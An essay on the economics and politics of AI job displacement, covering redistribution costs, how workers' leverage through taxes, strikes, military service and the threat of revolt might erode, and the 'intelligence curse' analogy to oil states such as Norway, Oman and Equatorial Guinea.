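The case for sharing is strongest when AI replaces nearly everyone, because the surplus is then huge and most voters want a share of it. But in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan writes that there are no easy answers to unemployment that is "large scale but not universal."

In Rajan's bad scenario, a few AI companies pull ahead of their competitors and charge high prices. Customers pay because AI lets them employ fewer office workers. Those workers look for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. Governments could tax the AI companies and their shareholders but would struggle to decide who should get the money, because it is hard to tell someone who lost a job to AI from someone who lost it because their employer was badly run. Rajan notes that governments have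 had trouble helping workers hurt by foreign trade.

Paying everyone who is unemployed avoids that problem but creates another. Employers would still need people for many jobs but would have to offer higher wages to draw them away from generous benefits, so they would create fewer jobs. This matters in Rajan's case because automation is incomplete. If machines could do everything, the economy would lose very little when people stayed home.

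He thinks current trends point towards a gentler version, in which many similar AI systems compete and prices stay low. Businesses could then cut their own prices and expand, and people without work could buy more with their savings. In Nayebi's model, however, this competition shrinks the profits that a government could tax to fund payments. More of the gain would reach people as cheaper goods, which are of limited use to someone with no income.

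People who lose their work to AI may also be too few to form a voting majority. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the American economy over thirty years. In the most disruptive one, 6% of workers are permanently out of work, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. That would be a social disaster for roughly ten million people, but they would be far from a majority of voters. They would need allies among people who still had jobs and would pay some of the taxes.

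The windfall itself could be small for a long time. Jones thinks of production as a chain whose weakest links hold back the rest. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and he calculates that an *infinite* amount of it would make the country only 2% richer, because the other links would stay as they were. His simulations lead to explosive growth, but only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reviews his argument and finds strong reasons to expect modest effects over that period.

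The weak links are partly good news for workers, and Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are more of them today and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Uber drivers are in a worse position because a self-driving car can do nearly all of their job. So before any great boom, AI could leave some occupations without work while raising pay in others.

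AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers as a whole will do much better if AI is far better than humans at the jobs it takes. One reason is that AI only slightly cheaper than workers can still replace them, but it saves little money that could be used to compensate them. For example, if a company replaces someone paid $50,000 a year with an AI system that uses $45,000 worth of chips and electricity, it saves $5,000. If the government took all of that saving and gave it to the worker, it would replace a tenth of the lost pay. If the system used only $1,000 worth of chips and electricity, the saving would be $49,000, enough to replace nearly all of the lost pay.

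Some of those least worried about job loss also expect the least growth. ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers*, a column from an American technology think tank, calls predictions of massive job loss wrong and says that, with luck, AI will raise productivity growth from around 1% a year to 2%. At 2% a year, output per hour takes 35 years to double. That may be fine if nobody loses their job, but if the column is right about growth and wrong about jobs, such slow growth would do little to help the people who lose theirs.

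A bigger economy wouldn't fund the payments by itself, either. In their mildest scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private economy by half a percentage point, and that everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. Federal revenue also grows, but its share of GDP rises by only 0.14 percentage points. To pay out a much larger share of GDP, Congress would have to raise taxes or find another source of money.

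The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to climb from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. The faster growth in this scenario lowers the final figure by 39 points, but 30 of those points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Under current law, retirees' pensions rise with prices rather than wages, and fewer families qualify for benefits as incomes rise. The budget improves mostly because the government shares less of the new wealth. Dynan and her co-authors doubt that politicians would let this happen, since most kinds of federal spending have roughly kept pace with GDP for decades. If they are right, much of the saving would disappear.

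Drago and Laine worry that mass job loss may come before explosive growth. AI can take over office work as soon as the software is good enough, but explosive growth may have to wait for robots that can build factories and power stations. Until then, governments with high debts would have to support large numbers of people without the growth to pay for it. The American government would also lose tax revenue, most of which comes from people's pay.

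Free Systems reports a survey in which economists forecast unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, although they expect more people to leave the labor force. Their forecasts vary widely, mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The survey is weak evidence about any particular outcome, but a person who finds both extremes hard to believe should take Rajan's in-between case seriously. The arithmetic of sharing wealth is least reassuring in that case.

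### Countries with nothing to tax

The calculation so far has been about the country with the largest AI companies, but AI can also replace workers in other countries. If a bank in London replaces a call center in Manila with an AI system from California, the money it used to send to the Philippines goes to the United States. The Philippine government loses the taxes on the workers' pay and has no claim on the AI company's profits. British customers may get a cheaper service, and the American government may get more revenue, but the people who lost their jobs live in neither country.

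*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* agrees with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that if AI could do all work, a basic income would have to be global. Paying each of the world's eight billion people $12,000 a year would cost nearly $100 trillion, most of what the world now produces. Paying them $1,000 each would cost about $8 trillion, more than a quarter of the American economy. If that economy grew tenfold, the cost would be less than 3% of it, so a rich enough AI power could afford the payments. But it might not choose to make them. Rich countries' foreign aid has never reached $300 billion a year in total, and unemployed people in other countries can't vote in American elections.

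Poorer countries could tax land, minerals and consumption, and cheap AI doctors and teachers could do a lot of good where human ones are scarce. But these countries would still need something to sell abroad to pay for the AI or the hardware to run it. Countries with valuable minerals would be better placed than those that had planned to grow rich through their people's labor.

### Being able to pay and having a reason to

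In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a future in which machines leave human expertise with no economic value. They think the central challenge would then be to keep democracy stable without a labor market that spreads income widely. They borrow the phrase "intolerable abundance" from the economist Herbert Simon.

The main objection to treating job loss as a problem of sharing wealth is that a government may be able to support people but have little reason to do it. The United States could already pay everyone $12,000 a year with taxes below French levels, and it has not chosen to. Most people don't depend on that choice today, because employers who want their work have to pay for it, but they would depend on it if nobody wanted their work.

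Optimists answer that the unemployed could still vote. Drago and Laine doubt that voting would be enough. If they are right about why governments invest in people, governments would have less reason to pay the unemployed just as they became able to afford it easily.

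## Why useful work has given people political leverage

Governments have always needed money, labor, soldiers and obedience from ordinary people. People could refuse to supply these, at some risk to themselves, and rulers often found it easier to offer them something in return than to force them.

Useful work gives people political leverage when they can refuse to do it. Enslaved workers on Caribbean sugar plantations made their owners rich but had almost no say over their own lives, because the owners could compel them to work. AI threatens the leverage of workers who can refuse by giving rulers and employers another way to get the work done.

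### Taxes

Rulers needed money to fight wars, and taking it by force was slow and expensive. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive to their subjects because they relied on those subjects for taxes and soldiers. The political scientist Margaret Levi emphasized how much taxation depends on people paying willingly. A state can punish a few evaders, but it can't watch every farmer and shopkeeper, and people pay more readily when they think they get something in return. The English Parliament gained much of its influence by making kings listen to complaints before it approved their taxes.

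Kulveit and colleagues draw on both writers and point out that a government living on taxes also gains when its citizens are productive. Suppose it spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If it collects 30% of the increase, it gets back $150,000, which is more than it spent. If AI cuts the increase in earnings to $50,000, the government gets back only $15,000. It might still pay for schools, but it would need a reason other than tax revenue.

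Refusing to pay tax already gives people little leverage in rich countries, where employers deduct most income tax before paying workers. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, whatever leverage taxpayers still have would pass to those companies. A finance minister would worry about offending them and could worry less about everyone else, as in states that depend on oil revenue. People on state benefits would still pay sales taxes, but with money the government had given them.

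### Strikes

Employers need people to come to work, and governments need trains, ports and power stations to run. By stopping work, workers have won higher pay and shorter hours, and sometimes political rights. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) recounts that strikes and demonstrations came before Sweden's suffrage reform of 1909. In November 1918, workers' protests grew so large that Swedish conservatives feared a revolution and gave up their resistance to full democracy.

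A strike can cost a country far more than the strikers' wages. In an economy that produces 1,000 a year and pays 600 of it to workers, a general strike stops nearly all production, because machines and buildings produce little with nobody to run them. Each week of the strike costs the country about 19.2, of which the strikers lose 11.5 in pay and the owners lose 7.7 in profits.

Now suppose machines can keep 90% of output going without people. A week's strike then costs 1.9. At 99% it costs 0.2, and when nothing depends on human work it costs nothing. Employers might even gain, since they would save the wages. The strike loses its force this way whether or not the government could put down a revolt.

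Strikes could stop working well before that point. To outlast a strike, an employer only needs AI that can fill in until the strikers run out of savings, even if it can't replace them permanently. Kulveit and colleagues also mention that people can quietly refuse jobs they object to. A company whose business most people find repugnant may have trouble hiring today, but it would have no trouble staffing itself with AI.

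Small groups in essential jobs could keep their leverage for much longer. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62% raise over six years. The last electricians able to keep a data center running might do even better. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and nothing would oblige them to share their gains with unemployed people.

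### Soldiers and police

For most of the twentieth century, a country that expected a major war needed a large part of its male population to fight. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses two centuries of tax records from twenty countries to study what people got in return. Countries that mobilized a mass army, meaning at least 2% of the population, raised their top tax rates far more than countries that didn't. The United States, for example, raised its top income tax rate from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Giving more people the vote had much less effect on taxes on the rich.

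Scheve and Stasavage explain this in terms of fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it seemed right to take money from rich men, many of whom were profiting from the war. Governments at war are also desperate for revenue, which must account for some of the increase. But a government that only needs revenue can tax everyone, and these governments raised taxes on the rich in particular.

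The need for mass armies faded long before AI. The United States ended conscription in 1973, when its top income tax rate was 70%. The rate is now 37%. This fall fits Scheve and Stasavage's account, though many other things changed over those fifty years. But spending on pensions and health care kept growing. Americans lost one source of leverage but kept most of their government benefits, perhaps because they still had other sources of leverage.

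Rulers also need armed people to keep them in power at home. Kulveit and colleagues describe two resulting limits on their power. If a government treats the groups its soldiers and police come from too badly, those soldiers and police may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. In Germany in 1918, units of the armed forces revolted, and the old elite accepted democracy partly to avoid something worse. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, to the extent that they work, would weaken both limits.

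### Votes and the threat of revolt

The unemployed would still have their votes. The pessimists' reply is that people got the vote because they could cause trouble.

Acemoglu and Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who could then tax them. They answer that the elites feared revolution. A simplified version of their model shows how such a threat turns into income. (In the original, a revolt always succeeds, and what varies is how much of the economy survives it.)

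Suppose total income is 1,000 and a revolt would destroy 30% of it. The poor would get the remaining 700 if they won and nothing if they lost. If their probability of winning is *p*, they can expect *p* × 700 on average from revolting. The elite must leave them at least that much to keep the peace.

| Chance that revolt succeeds | Total income | Least the poor must be left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 350 |
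| 2% | 1,000 | 14 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 140 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 350 |

If the poor have a 50% chance of winning, they must get at least 350. If automated security forces reduce that chance to 2%, the minimum falls to 14. Growth offsets some of this drop because a richer country is a bigger prize, but the economy would have to grow 25-fold to bring the minimum back to 350.

In this model, losing work alone increases what the poor can demand. Suppose they earn 400 and have an even chance of winning a revolt. A revolt offers them only 350, so the elite can leave them alone. If AI then cuts their earnings to 100, the elite must pay them another 250 to prevent a revolt. The poor lose this leverage if *p*, their chance of winning, also falls to 2%. A revolt then offers them only 14, so the elite can stop the payments and even take 86 of the 100 they still earn.

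So someone who fears for the unemployed has to explain why revolt would become hopeless, not just point to the lost jobs. The example also assumes that people care only about their average income. Most people would refuse a 98% chance of prison or death for any amount of money, which further weakens the threat of revolt, though anger or pride could make some fight anyway.

### Why elites gave votes and not money

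An elite that fears a revolt would seemingly prefer to hand out money and keep its power, but according to Acemoglu and Robinson, nobody would believe the payments would last. Revolts are possible only in some years, perhaps after a lost war or in a depression. Once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying.

Suppose the poor earn 200 a year, and taxing the rich could raise that to 400. Beyond that point, the rich would move their capital where the state couldn't tax it. Suppose also that the poor are able to revolt in one year out of ten, and that a revolt would give them an expected 350 a year from then on. If the rich offer them 400 in the years when they could revolt, the poor can still expect only 200 in the other nine, an average of 220, so they would do better to revolt. The rich can prevent this by giving the poor the vote, because poor voters are the majority and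 can set taxes even in years when they couldn't revolt.

But if nine years in ten are dangerous, the same offer is worth 380 a year on average, and the poor accept it without getting the vote. Oddly, this implies that elites are less likely to share power with a poor population that is always ready to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, built a welfare state under Bismarck and became a democracy only after the First World War. Britain and France had weaker workers' movements and extended the vote sooner.

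South Korea also shared wealth decades before it became a democracy. Its government redistributed half of the country's farmland in the 1949 reform, when it feared communism. But Kulveit and colleagues attribute the country's democracy to the state's need for educated workers, which led it to invest in schools. Both explanations fit, so South Korea's history isn't evidence for one over the other.

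If AI made revolt permanently impossible, people without a vote would have no way to get more than they earned. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the vote back, so in their model poor people who already have it keep their 400 even then. Taken literally, this is good news for unemployed citizens of a democracy.

The pessimists have to reject that assumption, and they have some reason to. Acemoglu and Robinson defend it by saying that excluding people becomes harder once they can vote and have formed parties. But it is harder partly because strikes and unrest would follow, and AI could reduce both. France's 1848 revolution brought universal male suffrage, but by 1850 new restrictions had taken the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon staged his coup a year later. Modern democracies have stronger courts and parties than the Second Republic did, but nobody knows how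 long these would last if their defenders could no longer halt the economy or hold mass protests.

The model also suggests that people who expect to lose their leverage should ask, while they still have it, for something that is hard to take back rather than a benefit that the government can cancel next year.

### Did fear really win the vote?

Lord Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform in 1831 after years of riots, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in Hyde Park also preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a change of values can't explain why elites extended the vote when they did, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe decades earlier, and elites in Sweden and Germany extended it much later than those in Britain and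 France.

Grey's speech doesn't prove much, because a politician who wants to frighten his colleagues into reform will talk about revolution whether or not he expects one. A better test is whether places with more unrest gave more support to reform. Aidt and Franck (2015) ran this test in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, using the Swing riots, an uprising of English farm laborers that began in August 1830. The laborers smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work.

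Britain held a general election just before most of the riots and another in the spring of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Between the two, the share of English seats held by the pro-reform Whigs and their allies rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the election results, adjusting for earlier support for the Whigs and for the local economy. Each nearby riot was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the reformers' share of seats. By that estimate, the riots account for about half of the overall increase.

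Local discontent might have caused both the riots and the Whig victories. To address this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots started near Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, and spread along the roads. The walking time from Sevenoaks to a constituency helps predict how many riots happened there, and it shouldn't otherwise have affected how people voted. With this method, the estimated effect of each riot is about five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase. Riots more than 50 kilometers away made no detectable difference. If the affected areas had already been leaning towards the Whigs, the location of the riots should also have predicted the results of the election held before most of them, but it didn't.

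Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalyzed the data and disputes the result. He attributes the jump between the two estimates to the method, which didn't allow for riots having different effects in different places, or for each additional riot mattering more or less than the one before. He concludes that the evidence doesn't show that the riots got the bill passed, or that fear of revolution moved voters to the Whigs. The smaller estimate doesn't depend on the Sevenoaks method, but it is more exposed to the problem that method was meant to solve.

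Aidt and Franck found that fear played a smaller role among politicians than among voters. In March 1831, the House of Commons passed an early version of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, they compared members of parliament whose areas had seen riots, peaceful meetings or petitions, and checked who stood to gain from the redrawn seats. Riots in the countryside had no influence on how members voted. Violence in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more, and some members voted for reform because it suited their careers. Because the bill passed by only one vote, any of these influences could have decided the result.

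The farm laborers did not get the vote in 1832. The government suppressed their rising and transported hundreds of them to Australia. The new law enfranchised mostly the middle class, and the electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Most rural laborers had to wait for the reform of 1884. The 1832 reform fits awkwardly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which extending the vote reassures the poor only if it makes them the majority. The laborers' unrest may have helped to win power for somebody else, which is an uncomfortable precedent for people who lose their work to machines.

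Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports evidence from Europe beyond Britain. When a neighboring country had a revolution, the odds of suffrage reform were 75% higher, which would raise a 10% chance of reform to about 16%. The link was stronger between countries that shared a language, so neighbors may have been adopting the revolutionaries' ideas as well as fearing a revolution of their own.

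Unrest probably made some reforms happen sooner, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that elites extended the vote only out of fear. This weakens the pessimists' argument a little, because if petitions and persuasion also won people the vote, people might be able to keep it by the same means.

Winning the vote also did less for the poor than the model implies. Britain's experience was encouraging, as the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100% between 1870 and 1900, and pensions and unemployment insurance followed before the First World War. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not consistently reduce inequality after taxes. Where land was very unequally owned, for instance, inequality tended to rise after democratization. An unemployed majority could therefore keep its votes and still get little money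 through them.

### People who get support without working

One objection to this argument is Bruenig's point that governments already support many people who cannot work. The American government spends about 5% of national output on Social Security, which pays retirees, disabled workers and their families. Most of the retirees will never work again, can't strike effectively and would be of little use in a revolt. Children get schooling for more than a decade before they pay any income tax, and people with severe lifelong disabilities get care although nobody expects them to pay it back.

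Moral argument has also moved governments to act against powerful interests. In 1833, Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, around 40% of the government's annual spending. The enslaved people received none of it. Enslaved people had resisted, including in a large revolt that began in Jamaica in December 1831, and the electoral reform of 1832 had reduced the slave owners' influence in parliament. But hundreds of thousands of British people had also signed petitions against slavery although they stood to gain nothing from abolition, which is hard to explain with a theory about bargaining power.

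Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mainly because values changed. They don't think the suffragettes, who bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, posed a serious threat of revolution. They add that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor, so the elite had less to lose by allowing it. But many British politicians said that women had earned the vote by their work during the First World War, so their usefulness may have played some part too.

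The usual reply is that people who get support without working have relatives who work, and can vote themselves. A government that let pensioners starve would anger their children, whose taxes and labor it needs. Retired people also vote more than anyone else. In the 2024 American election, about three quarters of those over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. Many people also feel that pensioners paid for their pensions while they worked, a claim that someone who had never found a job couldn't make.

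Children, who can't vote, seem to get less secure support. Congress expanded payments to families with children in 2021, and the child poverty rate, counting government benefits as income, fell to 5.2%. Congress then let the expansion lapse, other pandemic aid also ended, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. The children had working parents who could vote, but that wasn't enough to keep the expanded payments. Poor people abroad can't vote in the countries that send them aid and have few relatives there. In 2024, rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in aid. People also feel less sympathy for those far away, so politics alone doesn't explain the difference in support.

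The worst case shows that relatives can help, but perhaps only a little. In 1940 and 1941, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, and its propaganda called such people "useless eaters." Churchmen protested, as did the victims' relatives, whose work the state badly needed, and in August 1941 Hitler officially halted the program. The killing continued by starvation and lethal injection. Germany was by then a dictatorship at war, and no democracy has done anything similar.

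Family ties and votes explain much of the support that people without jobs receive, but not all of it. Many countries care for disabled people who have no family and have never voted, which is hard to explain except by decency or law. But no country has tried to keep up such support when almost nobody works. Today the people who pay for pensions and care include the recipients' own children, and most of those paying expect to grow old themselves. If machines did nearly all the work, the money would have to come from whoever owned the machines.

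## The Intelligence Curse and the evidence from oil states

Some governments already rely on money that most of their citizens do little to produce. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil, and the oil would keep flowing even if most Saudis stopped working. Drago and Laine think AI could put every government and many companies in a similar position. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be poorer, less democratic or worse governed than others.

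### Why institutions would stop investing in people

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. Schooling, roads and honest courts pay a government back in taxes. A government may even pay for a safety net because people who can afford to fail are more willing to start businesses.

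If AI replaced human workers, governments would get their revenue by taxing the companies that make and use it. Those companies would earn no more if people were educated or healthy. Spending on people would no longer pay for itself, so governments and companies would spend the money on data centers, robots and power stations instead. People who had lost their wages would then lose their schools and benefits too, and would have little to offer in exchange for getting them back.

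Drago and Laine argue that jobs won't survive just because customers want a human. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for example, but this preference won't create jobs if nobody has a reason to fund the schools. Cafés have the same problem, because they need customers with incomes.

Companies need customers, but those customers don't have to be ordinary people. A mine could sell metal to a robot factory, which could sell robots back to the mine and to a billionaire who wants to colonize Mars. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run in loops like this.

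The argument works best for spending that really is an investment. It doesn't explain pensions, which governments already pay for other reasons.

Drago and Laine add that a state taxing AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. How far behind depends on how rich the state is. Suppose two countries each invest 40% of their output and grow 18% a year, and one of them diverts 1.4% of output from investment to its people. The $12,000 payment would cost that share of output in an American economy ten times its present size. If growth is proportional to investment, the paying country's economy is about 10% smaller than its rival's after twenty years. That gap might matter in an arms race, but it wouldn't force a government to let its people starve.

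### Money without talent

Laine had argued before the two wrote their series that AI would make existing wealth more powerful. Exceptional work is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin was much better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX still far outperformed it. Laine attributes such outcomes to talent, which is rare, hard for outsiders to recognize, and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most.

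Anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer without having to convince them that the project was worthwhile. An investor who now has to find a promising founder could pay for hundreds of AI-run startups instead. A talented person without money would have nothing scarce to sell. Drago and Laine therefore expect social mobility to stop, and think today's distribution of power may become permanent.

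This could happen even if everyone received a comfortable income from the state. "Permanent" may be too strong. Rich families can still invest in the wrong company or divide a fortune among many heirs, so wealth could still change hands among people who started with some. The argument is much stronger for people who start without wealth.

### A warning sign in the budget

The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when rich countries' budgets look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

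When a government gets much of its revenue from natural resources or a few companies, this can show that it depends less on its people's work, but not how it will treat them. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet the two countries treat their citizens very differently. In Ireland, corporate taxes brought in more than a quarter of tax revenue in 2022, and ten companies paid over half of those corporate taxes, but Irish voters have kept their schools and pensions.

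The sign could also come late or not at all. Companies that spend heavily on new data centers may report little taxable profit for years. A government might also tax AI through land or sales instead, which would keep corporate taxes low even as wages disappeared. Revenue from people's work would be a better sign to watch. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country, and a steep fall in that share would be hard to explain by anything other than disappearing wages.

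### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Scholars developed rentier-state theory in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to explain the oil monarchies of the Middle East. Early theorists argued that rulers who don't need taxes use oil money to buy consent. Citizens pay little tax and receive a lot from the state, so they have less reason to demand a say in government. Later formal models predict that a small elite will keep the money and neglect everyone else, which is mostly what Drago and Laine fear. If the early theorists were right, people in an AI-rich state might be comfortable but powerless, which Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment.

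Kuwait fits the early theory fairly well. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, which charges them no income tax. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. But the parliament had been the most assertive in the Gulf for decades, so generous benefits had not stopped Kuwaitis from wanting a say in government.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and dictatorship in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross found some support for three explanations. The first is that oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces the demand for democracy. The second is that it pays for security forces. The third is that oil makes a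 country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs where they might learn to organize. The first two could easily apply to AI. The third applies less well to countries whose people are already educated and have long been used to organizing, though both advantages might fade over a few generations without work.

Comparing countries by oil's share of their economies can mislead. Suppose two countries each pump $10 billion of oil a year. One has a good government and produces $190 billion of other things, so oil is 5% of its economy. The other has a government so bad that the rest of its economy has shrunk to $10 billion, so oil is half. The comparison would link oil dependence to bad government even though oil didn't cause the bad government.

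Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* by comparing each country with itself over time, using records going back as far as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as it relies more on oil, or at least end up less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

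Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that such a long period hides an effect that began in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry, prices soared, and the money went to the rulers. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data with this change in mind and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since the 1970s.

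This reply is plausible, since oil profits that go to shareholders in London can't do much to keep a dictator elsewhere in power. However, Andersen and Ross chose the turning point after seeing how the century had gone, and the decades after it provide less evidence than the full record. Oil money has probably helped some dictators survive, but the evidence that it brings down established democracies is much weaker.

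If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a lot who receives the income from AI. A government that took over its AI companies would be more like the oil states after nationalization. A government that left the profits with private owners would have less money of its own to rule with, but the owners would have more money to influence it.

### Why both sides cite Norway

Norway found its first major oil field in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries. As of 2025, the state's oil fund held more than $300,000 per Norwegian. An optimist can fairly say that Norway's government kept serving its people even with a huge oil income.

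Norway was a stable democracy before it had any oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, points out that it had been one since independence in 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. He finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway. The Intelligence Curse also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

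This is more encouraging for the United States or Germany than Drago and Laine's tone suggests, because rich democracies would face AI with institutions much more like Norway's in 1969 than Congo's. The outlook is worse for most of humanity, since only about 13% of people live in a liberal democracy.

Venezuela's history suggests that established democracies are also at risk. The country held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while depending largely on oil revenue, and some scholars credited the oil with keeping the peace between its parties. Governments after 1999 used their control of that revenue to weaken the courts, the press and the opposition, and the country became a dictatorship.

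Norway also differs from the future that Drago and Laine fear, because its government still needs its people. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs. If they all stopped working, the state would lose most of its income and have nobody to run the hospitals. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but no country has tested whether a democracy would survive if its government no longer needed its people.

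### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of two such countries by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023). Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Slightly above $8,000 | Slightly above $8,000 |
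| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 (Middle East) | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Child mortality fell by about 7% a year in Oman and about 2% a year in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison is somewhat biased in Oman's favor because Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's large fields opened only in the 1990s. Even so, after more than a decade of oil money, child mortality in Equatorial Guinea was higher than in the average country of a much poorer region.

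Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. They assume that rulers want above all to stay in power, and after that to keep as much money as they can. In the early 1970s, Oman's sultan was fighting a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and schools and clinics were a way to win people over. The president of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable mass movement, so he could keep the money for a small circle.

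This agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that elites share wealth when they fear revolt. If AI makes revolt hopeless, elites would lose this reason to share. Drago and Laine think a state with AI could spot nearly every plot and put down an uprising with cheap drones. They also argue that rulers who give in to a threat can go back to repression once it passes.

Oman has kept these benefits since the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s, and child mortality continued to fall for decades. The sultan may have come to care about his people's welfare, or doctors and teachers may have been hard to dismiss once hired. He may also never have felt entirely safe. When Omanis protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs within days. If fear of protest kept the benefits in place, they would be at risk once rulers no longer feared it.

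### How AI could be worse than oil

Oil runs out, or people stop buying it, so a ruler who plans ahead needs another source of income. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries, and it has allowed women to drive and brought many more of them into paid work. Drago and Laine connect these reforms to the need to diversify, and they doubt that rulers would have the same reason to diversify away from AI, which doesn't run out and keeps improving. The Saudi reforms also show how limited the benefits of being useful can be, since the government jailed several of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive.

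Oil states need few workers at the wells, and often hire foreigners, but they still need people to staff the ministries, the army and the police. AI and robots might do these jobs too, which would remove the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an order.

Another difference is that an oil state gets rich by selling to other countries, whose economies still run on human work and whose governments can impose sanctions. A country with its own AI, chips and energy could use them at home, so its rulers would care less about what foreigners thought of them.

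Norway's solution may also be harder to apply to AI. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because oil companies can't move the oil fields, whereas an AI company can build its next data center in another country.

### How AI could be easier on people than oil

The analogy with oil assumes that whoever controls AI can charge a lot for it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that competition will prevent this. Training the best model is expensive, but they say a competitor can produce an equally good one about six months later for a fraction of the price. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If the cost of railroad track had fallen that fast, a rival could have built a second line two years later for an eighth of the cost of the first.

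In one scenario, the world economy in 2045 is about six times as large as today's, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. Their combined profits would be about 0.06% of world output. Even if governments took all of it and shared it equally among eight billion people, each person would get $50 a year, which is too little to sustain a rentier state.

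Vipra and Korinek (2023) took the opposite view in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. OpenAI had a clear lead at the time, but by late 2024 sixteen laboratories had released models better than the one that gave it that lead. So far, this supports Goldstein and Salib's view.

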